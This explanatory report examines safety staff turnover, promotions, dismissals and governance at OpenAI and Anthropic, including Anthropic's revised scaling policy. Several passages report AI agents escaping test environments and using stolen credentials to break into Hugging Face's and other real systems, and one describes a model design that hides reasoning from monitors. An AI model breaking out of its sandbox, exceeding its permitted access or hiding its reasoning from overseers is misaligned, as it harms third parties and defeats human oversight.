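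None of the study's six categories covers safety jobs, so they cannot be separated out. A safety researcher whose job description mentions machine learning would probably count as an AI worker, but a policy specialist might not. Someone with the title "member of technical staff", which is common at OpenAI and Anthropic, would probably not count unless their job description named an AI technology.

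The study also covers only publicly traded companies, which OpenAI and Anthropic were not. It treats subsidiaries as part of their parent company, so a move from Google to DeepMind would not appear. The researchers could search the same records for safety staff using a list of terms, but searching only for "safety" would also return many factory inspectors.

Fletcher and Khan claim more directly that OpenAI's most safety-focused researchers tend to move to Anthropic. They also write that OpenAI's safety-oriented leaders dispersed into several new organisations, which better fits the careers in their paper. They mapped about 60 named people, mostly leaders, and about 40 organisations. Their main recent example of a move to Anthropic is Leike, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI earlier. But Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, Weng went to Thinking Machines, and John Schulman, who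 helped to develop training with human feedback, spent only a few months at Anthropic before he joined Thinking Machines.

OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from an AGI safety job at Anthropic to be its head of preparedness, as techyes' *OpenAI poached its new safety executive from Anthropic* reported. His team was supposed to monitor catastrophic risks. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved the team and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

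### Who stays

Burleigh's 2025 retention figures, which ranged from 64% at Meta to 80% at Anthropic, cover all kinds of staff. Comparable figures for 2026 do not seem to be public.

An older estimate, one of the few for safety staff alone, comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024. In August 2024 he told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety there remained, and he described people "individually giving up" over the year. Burleigh reported that 67% of OpenAI's staff remained after two years. If they left at a steady rate, about 87%, or 26 of 30, would remain after eight months, so Kokotajlo's figure implies that AGI safety staff left more than three times as fast as their colleagues.

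The comparison is rough. Kokotajlo was a critic of OpenAI and made his estimate from outside the company. OpenAI also closed its superalignment team that year, and the departures may have included people who moved to other jobs in the company. His figure suggests a wave of departures at one company in one year, but it does not show that safety staff usually leave sooner.

Leaders outside safety have also been leaving. Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead work on Gemini, left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left it for Anthropic. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left to start a company. Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported the departures of OpenAI's heads of safety and ethics and its chief futurist, as well as its chief revenue officer and former chief operating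 officer. To show that safety leaders leave unusually often, a researcher would need to compare the share of people who leave each kind of post.

### Careers that nobody counts

Lists of leaders leave out everyone who was never promoted, so they can't show whether safety researchers are promoted less often than their colleagues unless we also know how many people started in each group. Suppose a company has 40 safety researchers and 400 capabilities researchers, and a tenth of each group become vice presidents. Safety researchers would hold only 4 of the 44 posts, even though both groups had the same chance of promotion. If the company had promoted 4 of only 20 safety researchers, they would hold the same share of posts despite having twice the chance of their colleagues.

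Press coverage distorts the picture further. Journalists write about a head of safety who resigns in protest, but rarely about a safety researcher who spends six years at the same level and then moves to a bank. They may also miss one who becomes a director. Leaving out stalled careers makes safety careers look better than they are, while leaving out promotions makes them look worse, and nobody knows which omission is more common.

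People also change specialism, so the results depend on the date a study uses. Weng would count as an applied researcher at one date, a safety leader at another and perhaps a capabilities researcher now. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela helped oversee OpenAI's preparedness work and then moved to lead its recruiting, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). He might count as a loss to safety work, or as a senior leader with safety experience who now influences hiring.

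A fair comparison of promotion rates would have to follow everyone who held a safety job at an AI company in a given year, including those who later left the industry. Outsiders could find many of their names on published papers and online profiles, but not their job levels.

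## OpenAI: safety leaders, reorganisations and dismissals

Outsiders cannot see job levels at OpenAI, but they can trace who held each of the main safety posts because so many safety leaders have left publicly since 2023. Some people in these posts ran research teams, while others could only advise. None appears to have been able to stop a launch alone.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. Sutskever was also chief scientist and a board member, so he could vote on whether to keep the chief executive.

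AI researchers need computing power to run experiments on large models. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its 2023 computing power was less generous than it sounds, because the amount was fixed and spread over four years while the company kept buying more. If OpenAI's total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total.

Sutskever soon lost much of his authority. In November 2023 he and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman returned five days later after pressure from employees and investors (Fortune, 2025), and Sutskever lost his board seat. Sutskever then seemed to disappear from view (Fortune, 2024). He remained chief scientist, but the team no longer had a leader on the board.

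Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days, moving its work into other research groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team told Fortune later that month that OpenAI had never delivered the share of computing power it promised. If they were right, a public promise and a co-leader with one of the highest titles in the company were not enough to secure that share.

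Leike also told his former colleagues that he believed they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed, though they had less authority than he had just given up.

John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the alignment work and left for Anthropic in August 2024. Unlike Leike, he said that he was not leaving for lack of support, and that OpenAI's leaders were committed to investing in alignment research. The company may have given alignment research more resources after Leike's public complaint, or Schulman may have found it easier to get them because he was a co-founder.

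Fortune (2024) reported that more junior safety staff, including Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had left before Leike resigned. It also reported that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments during this period between the commercial team and researchers who put safety first. Safety staff could therefore take a dispute to someone senior, but she was also responsible for releasing products. Murati left in September 2024.

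### The AGI Readiness team

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, assessed how well prepared the company and the rest of the world were for AGI. He resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company, and OpenAI disbanded his team, as Obsolete's *End of an Era* reported.

Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading AI company, nor the world was ready. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He also wanted more freedom to publish, and said he had already told executives and the board a good deal about what the company needed to do. Some commentators inferred that the executives and board had stopped listening, though Brundage did not say so. He later founded a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

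Another safety researcher, Steven Adler, left soon afterwards. In January 2025 he called the race to build AGI a very risky gamble. He was criticising the whole industry, so his remark is little evidence of how OpenAI had treated him.

### The heads of Preparedness

The Preparedness team tested OpenAI's models for catastrophic risks and looked for ways to reduce them. Its head could report that a model was dangerous, but the company's leadership decided what to do about it.

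Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became the team's first head in October 2023. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning and said he would still do some safety work. Journalists treated the move as the removal of a safety executive. It may have advanced Madry's career, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model two months later and reasoning became central to its research.

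Joaquin Quiñonero Candela was the next head. In spring 2025 he announced he had become an intern on a team working on AI for healthcare, because years of management had taken him away from writing code. OpenAI said he had been closely involved in revising its safety framework and would probably keep some role in preparedness. Within months he was running the company's recruiting, a senior role outside safety.

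OpenAI then appears to have gone without a separate head of Preparedness until early 2026. An internal advisory group took over much of the oversight, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, a safety leader who had been at the company for about five years. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised the post at a salary of $555,000 plus equity. The salary suggests that OpenAI valued the work, though it may also have had to offer that much to attract anyone to a post that two people had left in under two years.

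The successful candidate, Dylan Scandinaro, started in February 2026, according to Fame Systems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026). He was the third head in less than two and a half years. Each new head had little time to learn the team's tests and win the trust of the people who decide on launches.

### The Mission Alignment team

Altman announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead a new Mission Alignment team to promote OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In early 2026 the company disbanded the team and moved its seven employees to other groups, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became chief futurist.

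Achiam's team of seven was charged with promoting OpenAI's mission and had to influence norms almost entirely by persuasion. His new title sounded grander than the old one, but he no longer had the team. He resigned in July 2026, about five months after taking the new title.

### The reorganisation of July 2026

Johannes Heidecke was one of the clearest examples of promotion in AI safety. *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that he joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst and became head of safety systems three years later, when Lilian Weng left. His work covered training methods that reward a model for following explicit rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities (Stan, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, 2026).

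In July 2026 Heidecke told staff he was leaving. OpenAI had just put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who reported to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, took over from Heidecke on an interim basis and reported to Glaese. If Jain wanted to delay a launch and Glaese disagreed, Jain would have to appeal to someone above her own manager.

Chen explained the change in a memo to staff. He wrote that OpenAI was training models much more often and releasing them much faster, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He did not say whether anyone had considered slowing the releases down.

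Heidecke was one of several safety leaders to leave that summer. Gizmodo reported that Achiam had resigned a few days before the news about Heidecke. Agarwal also left in July, and in August the Financial Times reported that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left after less than a year. Axios grouped these departures with those of OpenAI's business executives. Greg Brockman, the company's president, was rebuilding the leadership before an expected stock-market listing, and one person familiar with the changes called the departures an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. It is unclear whether that person meant to include the safety leaders, and nobody has published evidence that they had performed badly.

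### Lost independence or a seat in research

*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, in the newsletter AI Datumpoint, argued that the new structure matters more than the number of people who left. Glaese and Chen are each responsible for both research progress and safety. A launch that helps one part of their job may make the other harder, and they can settle the conflict between themselves before anyone outside research hears of it. NASA's safety staff were in a similar position when they depended on the shuttle programme for money.

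Critics can also point out that, by Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Chen would have had less reason to reorganise again if the earlier arrangement had solved the coordination problem. However, OpenAI had grown very quickly in the meantime, and a structure that suited a smaller company might have stopped working.

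The interviews with responsible-AI staff give some support to Chen's argument that the change would involve safety staff earlier. Glaese, who has a safety background, also took on a larger role, the kind of post that safety staff are said to be denied.

Later events partly support each side. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* that around the start of October 2026 OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of its Astra model because it had failed the company's own safety tests. Safety tests could therefore still stop a major product launch under the new reporting line. But a few months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After that embarrassment, executives might have stopped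 a risky launch whoever was in charge of safety.

The strongest evidence for the first reading would be a case in which Jain's staff wanted to delay a launch, research leaders overruled them, and an independent head of safety would have had the power to refuse. No such case has become public. It is also unclear whom Heidecke reported to before the reorganisation, so it is hard to say how much independence the reorganisation could have removed.

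### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological risks and cybersecurity. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of the report, says nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before its stock-market listing.

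OpenAI denied the main claim the next day, when a spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI systems that improve themselves, all of whom reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

The two sides agree on most of the facts, including that different people are responsible for different dangers. They mostly dispute whether these people still form a team. Whether they are called a team matters less than whether someone below Jain has the time and authority to look at all the dangers together. For example, a model that is only moderately good at hacking and at biology might be dangerous when it combines the two, and specialists who each test one skill could miss this.

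The statement that Constantin quoted did not name a head of Preparedness. Fame Systems reported that Scandinaro would have a new focus. If the post no longer exists, OpenAI's safety staff have one fewer senior position to rise to, even if every test continues as before. But three specialists may now have more responsibility than they did under a single head. The spokesperson also called Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim".

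### Equity and silence

Until May 2024, employees who left OpenAI had a strong financial reason not to criticise it. Vox reported that month that the company asked them to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the clause existed. Under the company's documents, people who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was worth millions of dollars.

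Vox also reported a less obvious threat, that OpenAI's documents allowed it to exclude former employees from the share sales it organised. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so employees could usually turn them into cash only through these sales. A former employee could therefore keep the equity but be unable to sell it.

Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he believed this would cost him equity that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Speaking freely therefore required unusual conviction or financial security.

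Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published details of company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity. Altman had signed them, although he may not have read them in full. Within days the company dropped the terms and released former employees from their promises not to criticise it, except where OpenAI had made a matching promise.

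The terms applied to all staff, so they were not a penalty for safety work. They probably mattered more to safety staff, though, because a safety researcher who resigns over a danger is more likely to want to discuss the reason than a salesperson who leaves for better pay. People who resign can often complain as well, although Hirschman treated leaving and complaining as alternatives. OpenAI's terms attached a financial penalty to complaining after leaving.

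They also affect how to read the record. The jump in public criticism after May 2024 may partly come from people who were just as unhappy a year earlier but could not say so. Counting resignation letters could therefore overstate how much conditions got worse.

### The dismissals of 2024

Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI dismissed two researchers in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on safety and was an ally of Sutskever. Pavel Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team.

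Aschenbrenner later said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies and had shared it with board members. He said the company told him the memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned. The leak, by his account, was a safety planning document that he had sent to outside researchers for comments after removing sensitive details. OpenAI said the concerns he raised with the board had not led to his dismissal.

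### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

A similar dispute followed in 2026. On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*).

All three had worked on AI safety for years. Korbak had come from Anthropic and was the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni, a founding member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, had also worked on that investigation. Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute and helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She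 had also coined the term "pacing", which hundreds of OpenAI employees later used in a petition.

A week later they published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, answered the allegations they had heard:

- Korbak said in a separate post that OpenAI had told him, without putting it in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. According to the letter, the company was still developing its policies during the investigation, and he tried to follow them as they stood.
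- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. The letter says that he discussed this with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had received access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

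The three also denied giving The Information the material for an article about a new model design that would be harder to monitor. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff can read it for signs of deception or other problems. A design that hides the reasoning would remove this check. The researchers said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such designs.

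OpenAI denied punishing the researchers for their work, saying in a statement quoted by ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies, and told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. As of October 9 it had not said what the violations were. Employers often keep such details private for legal reasons, so OpenAI's silence does not show that its case was weak. The researchers had more reason to give details, but they also chose which ones to give.

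Both accounts could be largely true. The three may have broken the written rules while doing what colleagues had long accepted. Their letter is as much about norms as about the allegations. They wrote that if "conduct that was considered normal last month now constitutes grounds for sudden dismissal", nobody at the company knows what is allowed. Balesni believed that senior people supported his work, but that informal support evidently did not protect him when people with formal authority decided that he had gone too far.

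Safety staff may also be more exposed to this kind of dismissal even if a company applies its rules fairly. Korbak's job required him to discuss a serious incident with outsiders, and Balesni's required him to negotiate with competitors. An engineer who trains models has far fewer reasons to share confidential information with outsiders. If one in every thousand sensitive conversations with outsiders broke a rule, someone who had 200 a year would have about an 18% chance of breaking a rule at least once that year, compared with 1% for someone who had ten.

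To find out whether OpenAI treats safety staff more harshly, an investigator would need to know how many employees on other teams broke the same rules and what happened to them. The company has this information. Without it, three dismissals in one week are consistent with either retaliation or a single investigation into people who worked on related subjects.

Wang warned that colleagues who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". A junior tester who believes this may stay quiet even if the warning is wrong. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations and to keep its promises to let outside assessors in.

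Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. A senior safety leader can thus enforce a company's rules on safety staff, although some people expect such leaders to protect their teams from the rest of the company. The head of safety may have had good reasons or little choice.

### David Robinson's resignation

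On October 3, two days after the first report of the dismissals, The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, who had resigned from OpenAI's safety team. In it, he made a general argument about how OpenAI works. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) noted that TechCrunch reported no link between the events, despite their close timing.

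He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). A company uses these reports to tell the public how it tested a model and what it found. The work let him see closely how OpenAI prepared for launches, but it did not necessarily give him a say in whether a product went ahead.

OpenAI releases a product, watches for problems and then improves its safeguards, a method it calls "iterative deployment". Robinson objected that this "guarantees periodic failures", because the company learns about some dangers only when something goes wrong. The method works well when each failure is small. But he argued that the failures get bigger as models become more capable, and that the Hugging Face break-in was an example.

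He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, which use several layers of protection and slow planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. He praised his former colleagues as clever, hard-working people who tried to make good choices. He thought the problem was that the company rushed from one launch to the next.

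Robinson's claim is about norms. If it is right, putting a more careful person in charge of safety would help only if that person could also slow the launches. A new rule might not be enough either, because rushed staff tend to work around rules, as engineers did at the car companies Repenning and Sterman studied.

The comparison can reasonably be challenged, because engineers had decades of experience with nuclear reactors and understood the physics of how they fail, whereas nobody can yet list the ways an advanced AI model might go wrong. Releasing a weaker model first may be one of the few ways to find out. However, the Hugging Face incident happened during testing, so OpenAI cannot argue that it had to release a product to discover the problem. In response to the incident, the company said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers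 and improving its live monitoring of models.

Robinson said that after three and a half years he was among the longest-serving employees at OpenAI. The company's growth, rather than rapid turnover, explains much of this. OpenAI roughly tripled in size in the year to mid-2025, so even if nobody had left, someone who joined in early 2023 would by then have been there longer than about two-thirds of the staff. With his departure, OpenAI still lost one of the few people who could compare its latest launches with those of 2023.

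### Turnover and promotion

The table lists nine former leaders of OpenAI's main safety teams. It leaves out junior staff and Schulman, who led alignment work for only a few months.

| Post | Holder | Period | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment co-lead | Ilya Sutskever | July 2023 to May 2024 | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Superalignment co-lead | Jan Leike | July 2023 to May 2024 | Moved to Anthropic |
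| Head of AGI Readiness | Miles Brundage | Until October 2024 | Founded a non-profit |
| Head of safety systems, then vice president | Lilian Weng | 2023 to November 2024 | Co-founded Thinking Machines Lab |
| Head of safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | 2024 to July 2026 | Left OpenAI |
| Head of Preparedness | Aleksander Madry | October 2023 to July 2024 | Reasoning research at OpenAI |
| Head of Preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | 2024 to spring 2025 | Healthcare, then recruiting at OpenAI |
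| Head of Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026 (disputed) | New focus at OpenAI |
| Head of Mission Alignment | Joshua Achiam | September 2024 to early 2026 | Chief futurist, then left |

No safety leader with a known start date held the role for much longer than two years. Four of the nine first moved to another job inside OpenAI, so counting only resignations would miss almost half of the turnover. Counting everyone who stopped leading safety work would make OpenAI look worse, because it would include Madry and Candela, who may have been happy to move.

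High turnover can speed up promotion, because every departure creates a vacancy. Heidecke became head of safety systems because Weng left, and Jain replaced Heidecke when he left. If a post changes hands every 18 months, four people hold it in six years rather than one. But people promoted this way may have less influence than their titles suggest, because they have had little time to build up allies.

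Turnover among senior leaders was also high outside safety. Altman's deputy was among the business executives who left in the summer of 2026. The company's safety posts have been unstable, but nobody has shown that they were less stable than comparable posts in research or sales.

The case contains no direct evidence that safety staff were promoted more slowly than equally able colleagues. Heidecke rose from analyst to head of a large organisation in three years, and Glaese became a vice president. The people who publicly explained their departures did not complain about being passed over. Leike wrote about priorities and computing power, Brundage about freedom to publish, and Robinson about the lack of care before launches. Some may have had disappointments they preferred not to mention, and the press was much less likely to report the views of employees who never led a team.

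## Anthropic: safety researchers as founders and executives

Anthropic is the most obvious counterexample to the claim that safety work holds back people's careers. Former safety researchers helped found the company and still run it, and it was valued at $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Its record also gives some idea of whether leaders with a safety background run a company differently.

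### How the founders rose at OpenAI

Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he started out as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up medical research. He and Chris Olah were lead authors on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, while both were at Google. Amodei joined OpenAI that year and led its safety team. In 2017 he helped write an influential paper on training AI systems with human feedback, along with Tom Brown and Jan Leike, who was then at DeepMind.

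By December 2020 Amodei was vice president of research at OpenAI, his highest post there. When he left, OpenAI credited him with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3, its largest language models up to then, and with setting its research direction alongside Ilya Sutskever.

The table lists the seven people usually named as founders and their latest publicly reported roles. Fletcher and Khan also count Ben Mann, a former OpenAI engineer, as a co-founder.

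| Founder | Work at OpenAI | Role at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Safety research, then vice president of research | Chief executive |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy | President |
| Jared Kaplan | Scaling laws, as an outside researcher | Chief science officer |
| Sam McCandlish | Scaling laws | Chief architect |
| Tom Brown | Engineering of GPT-3 | Chief compute officer |
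| Jack Clark | Policy director | Head of public benefit |
| Chris Olah | Inner workings of models | Research on the same subject |

It is only partly true that safety researchers founded Anthropic. Only Olah and Daniela Amodei held jobs at OpenAI in 2020 that were mainly about safety, and she managed teams rather than doing research. Kaplan, McCandlish and Brown were best known for work that made language models larger and more capable. Investors probably backed the founders at least as much for knowing how to build a model like GPT-3 as for their views on risk.

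Dario Amodei's safety work is hard to separate from his capabilities work. He has said he wanted bigger models partly because training with human feedback worked poorly on small ones. His career shows that someone who began in safety could become a vice president at OpenAI within about four years, but it would be better evidence against the claim if he hadn't also worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3.

### Why they left

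Lazzaro reported that the founders left because they worried that OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. Amodei gave a slightly different account in a 2024 interview. He denied that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was the reason, and said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when you could leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

In Hirschman's terms, he chose exit over voice, even though he was one of the most senior people at OpenAI. If a vice president of research did not think he could change the company's norms enough from inside, promoting more safety staff to that level might not have changed them either.

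The founders hoped to influence other companies by competing with them, a strategy Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". In recruitment, for example, he asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

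### The Responsible Scaling Officer

A Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.0 (2026) gives the officer six duties. The most important is to approve decisions about developing or releasing models, based on the company's assessment of the risks. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, makes sure it has enough resources, checks major contracts against it and handles reports of violations.

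Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report on its models, and other employees look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then decide together whether the assessment is good enough and the company's plans can go ahead. The policy has no rule for what happens if the two disagree. None of OpenAI's former safety leaders is known to have had such a formal say over launches.

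Both known holders of the post have been founders with another large job, and neither had become known for safety research. McCandlish was also chief technology officer, and Kaplan, who took over in October 2024, was also chief science officer. A founder has the rank to refuse a launch, which most safety staff lack. But Kaplan had to judge the safety of models while helping to lead the research that produced them, a conflict of interest much like the one critics saw in OpenAI's 2026 reorganisation.

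Anthropic has since given outsiders more power to check these decisions. From April 2026, the trust that elects most of its board could ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and the company's choice of reviewers needed the trust's approval, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

### Hiring safety leaders

Anthropic has also hired people already known in AI safety. Leike came from OpenAI in 2024 and took charge of a new team set up to study how people can supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to check, whether a weak model can reliably train a stronger one, and how to automate alignment research. Evan Hubinger, who came from a non-profit that studies AI risk, leads alignment science. Holden Karnofsky, once one of the field's most important funders, joined later and worked on the company's safety framework.

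These appointments show that Anthropic gives authority to well-known safety researchers. They show less about how its junior safety staff advance, since Leike and Karnofsky were already prominent when they joined. Mrinank Sharma is a better example of someone rising inside the company. He joined in 2023 and by 2025 was leading a new safeguards research team, though he left about a year later.

### The promise to pause

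The first version of the policy, in September 2023, made conditional promises. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL, and defined the first levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. According to a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the system also required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

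The policy did affect what Anthropic built. In a post explaining later changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had developed better filters for dangerous requests to meet the ASL-3 standard, which it put into effect in May 2025. When it was unsure whether a model had reached a threshold, it added the safeguards anyway. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, as expected under the Race to the Top strategy.

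Anthropic has admitted to small lapses in following the policy. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this second change minor, but both changes arguably made the policy easier to follow.

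### Dropping the promise

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, ended the general promise to pause. Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.
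- Governments had been slow to regulate AI and had become more interested in competitiveness and growth.
- A single company might be unable to meet the requirements for more advanced models. The research organisation RAND had judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

Anthropic said that defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

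Anthropic also argued in version 3.0 that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". Kaplan told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor quoted a board member who preferred flexible responses to being tied "to the mast".

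The new policy still contains two promises to delay. If Anthropic has a model that could greatly accelerate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also wait if all its leading competitors can make such an argument and it cannot yet match them.

It makes no such promise if a careless competitor is close behind. Amodei writes that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this may be the usual situation. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. But a safety researcher who wants a pause can no longer point to a rule that requires one, and instead has to persuade the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

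Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. In a follow-up, Mowshowitz wrote that many people had relied on the earlier promises when making important decisions. If some of them were safety researchers deciding where to work, the promises helped Anthropic recruit, and other companies' promises may now be less persuasive.

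### The resignations of Sharma and Coxon

Sharma resigned on February 9, 2026, about two weeks before version 3.0 came out. In a public letter he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself and in the organisation. He said the world was in peril from several connected crises, not only from AI, and that he wanted to study poetry. He did not mention the coming policy change or complain about his career, so the letter is weak evidence about either. It does show that a safety team leader felt pressure at Anthropic to set important values aside.

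Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

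Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, so he was not on the safety staff. His resignation shows that capabilities staff can have the same worries as safety staff. He left two months before his stock options would have vested (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*), so he apparently gave up a good deal of money.

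Hubinger, a team leader, replied publicly the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...". He wrote this under his own name shortly before a stock-market listing, so he probably did not expect to lose his job over it. Anthropic also says in its policy that it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. OpenAI's agreements could be used that way before May 2024.

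Anthropic's leaders were open about the danger and may have been more concerned about such accidents than OpenAI's leaders, but the company still had a serious failure. In the summer of 2026, within about a week of OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had also escaped from tests and got into real computer systems, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Both companies paused some tests while they added safeguards.

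### The statement of November 2026

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety organised a public attack on the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests.

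More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they included safety researchers, AI ethicists and people who want AI built as fast as possible. They probably did not all sign for the same reason. Some signatories run or founded other AI companies, and Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, has advised Anthropic's competitor xAI.

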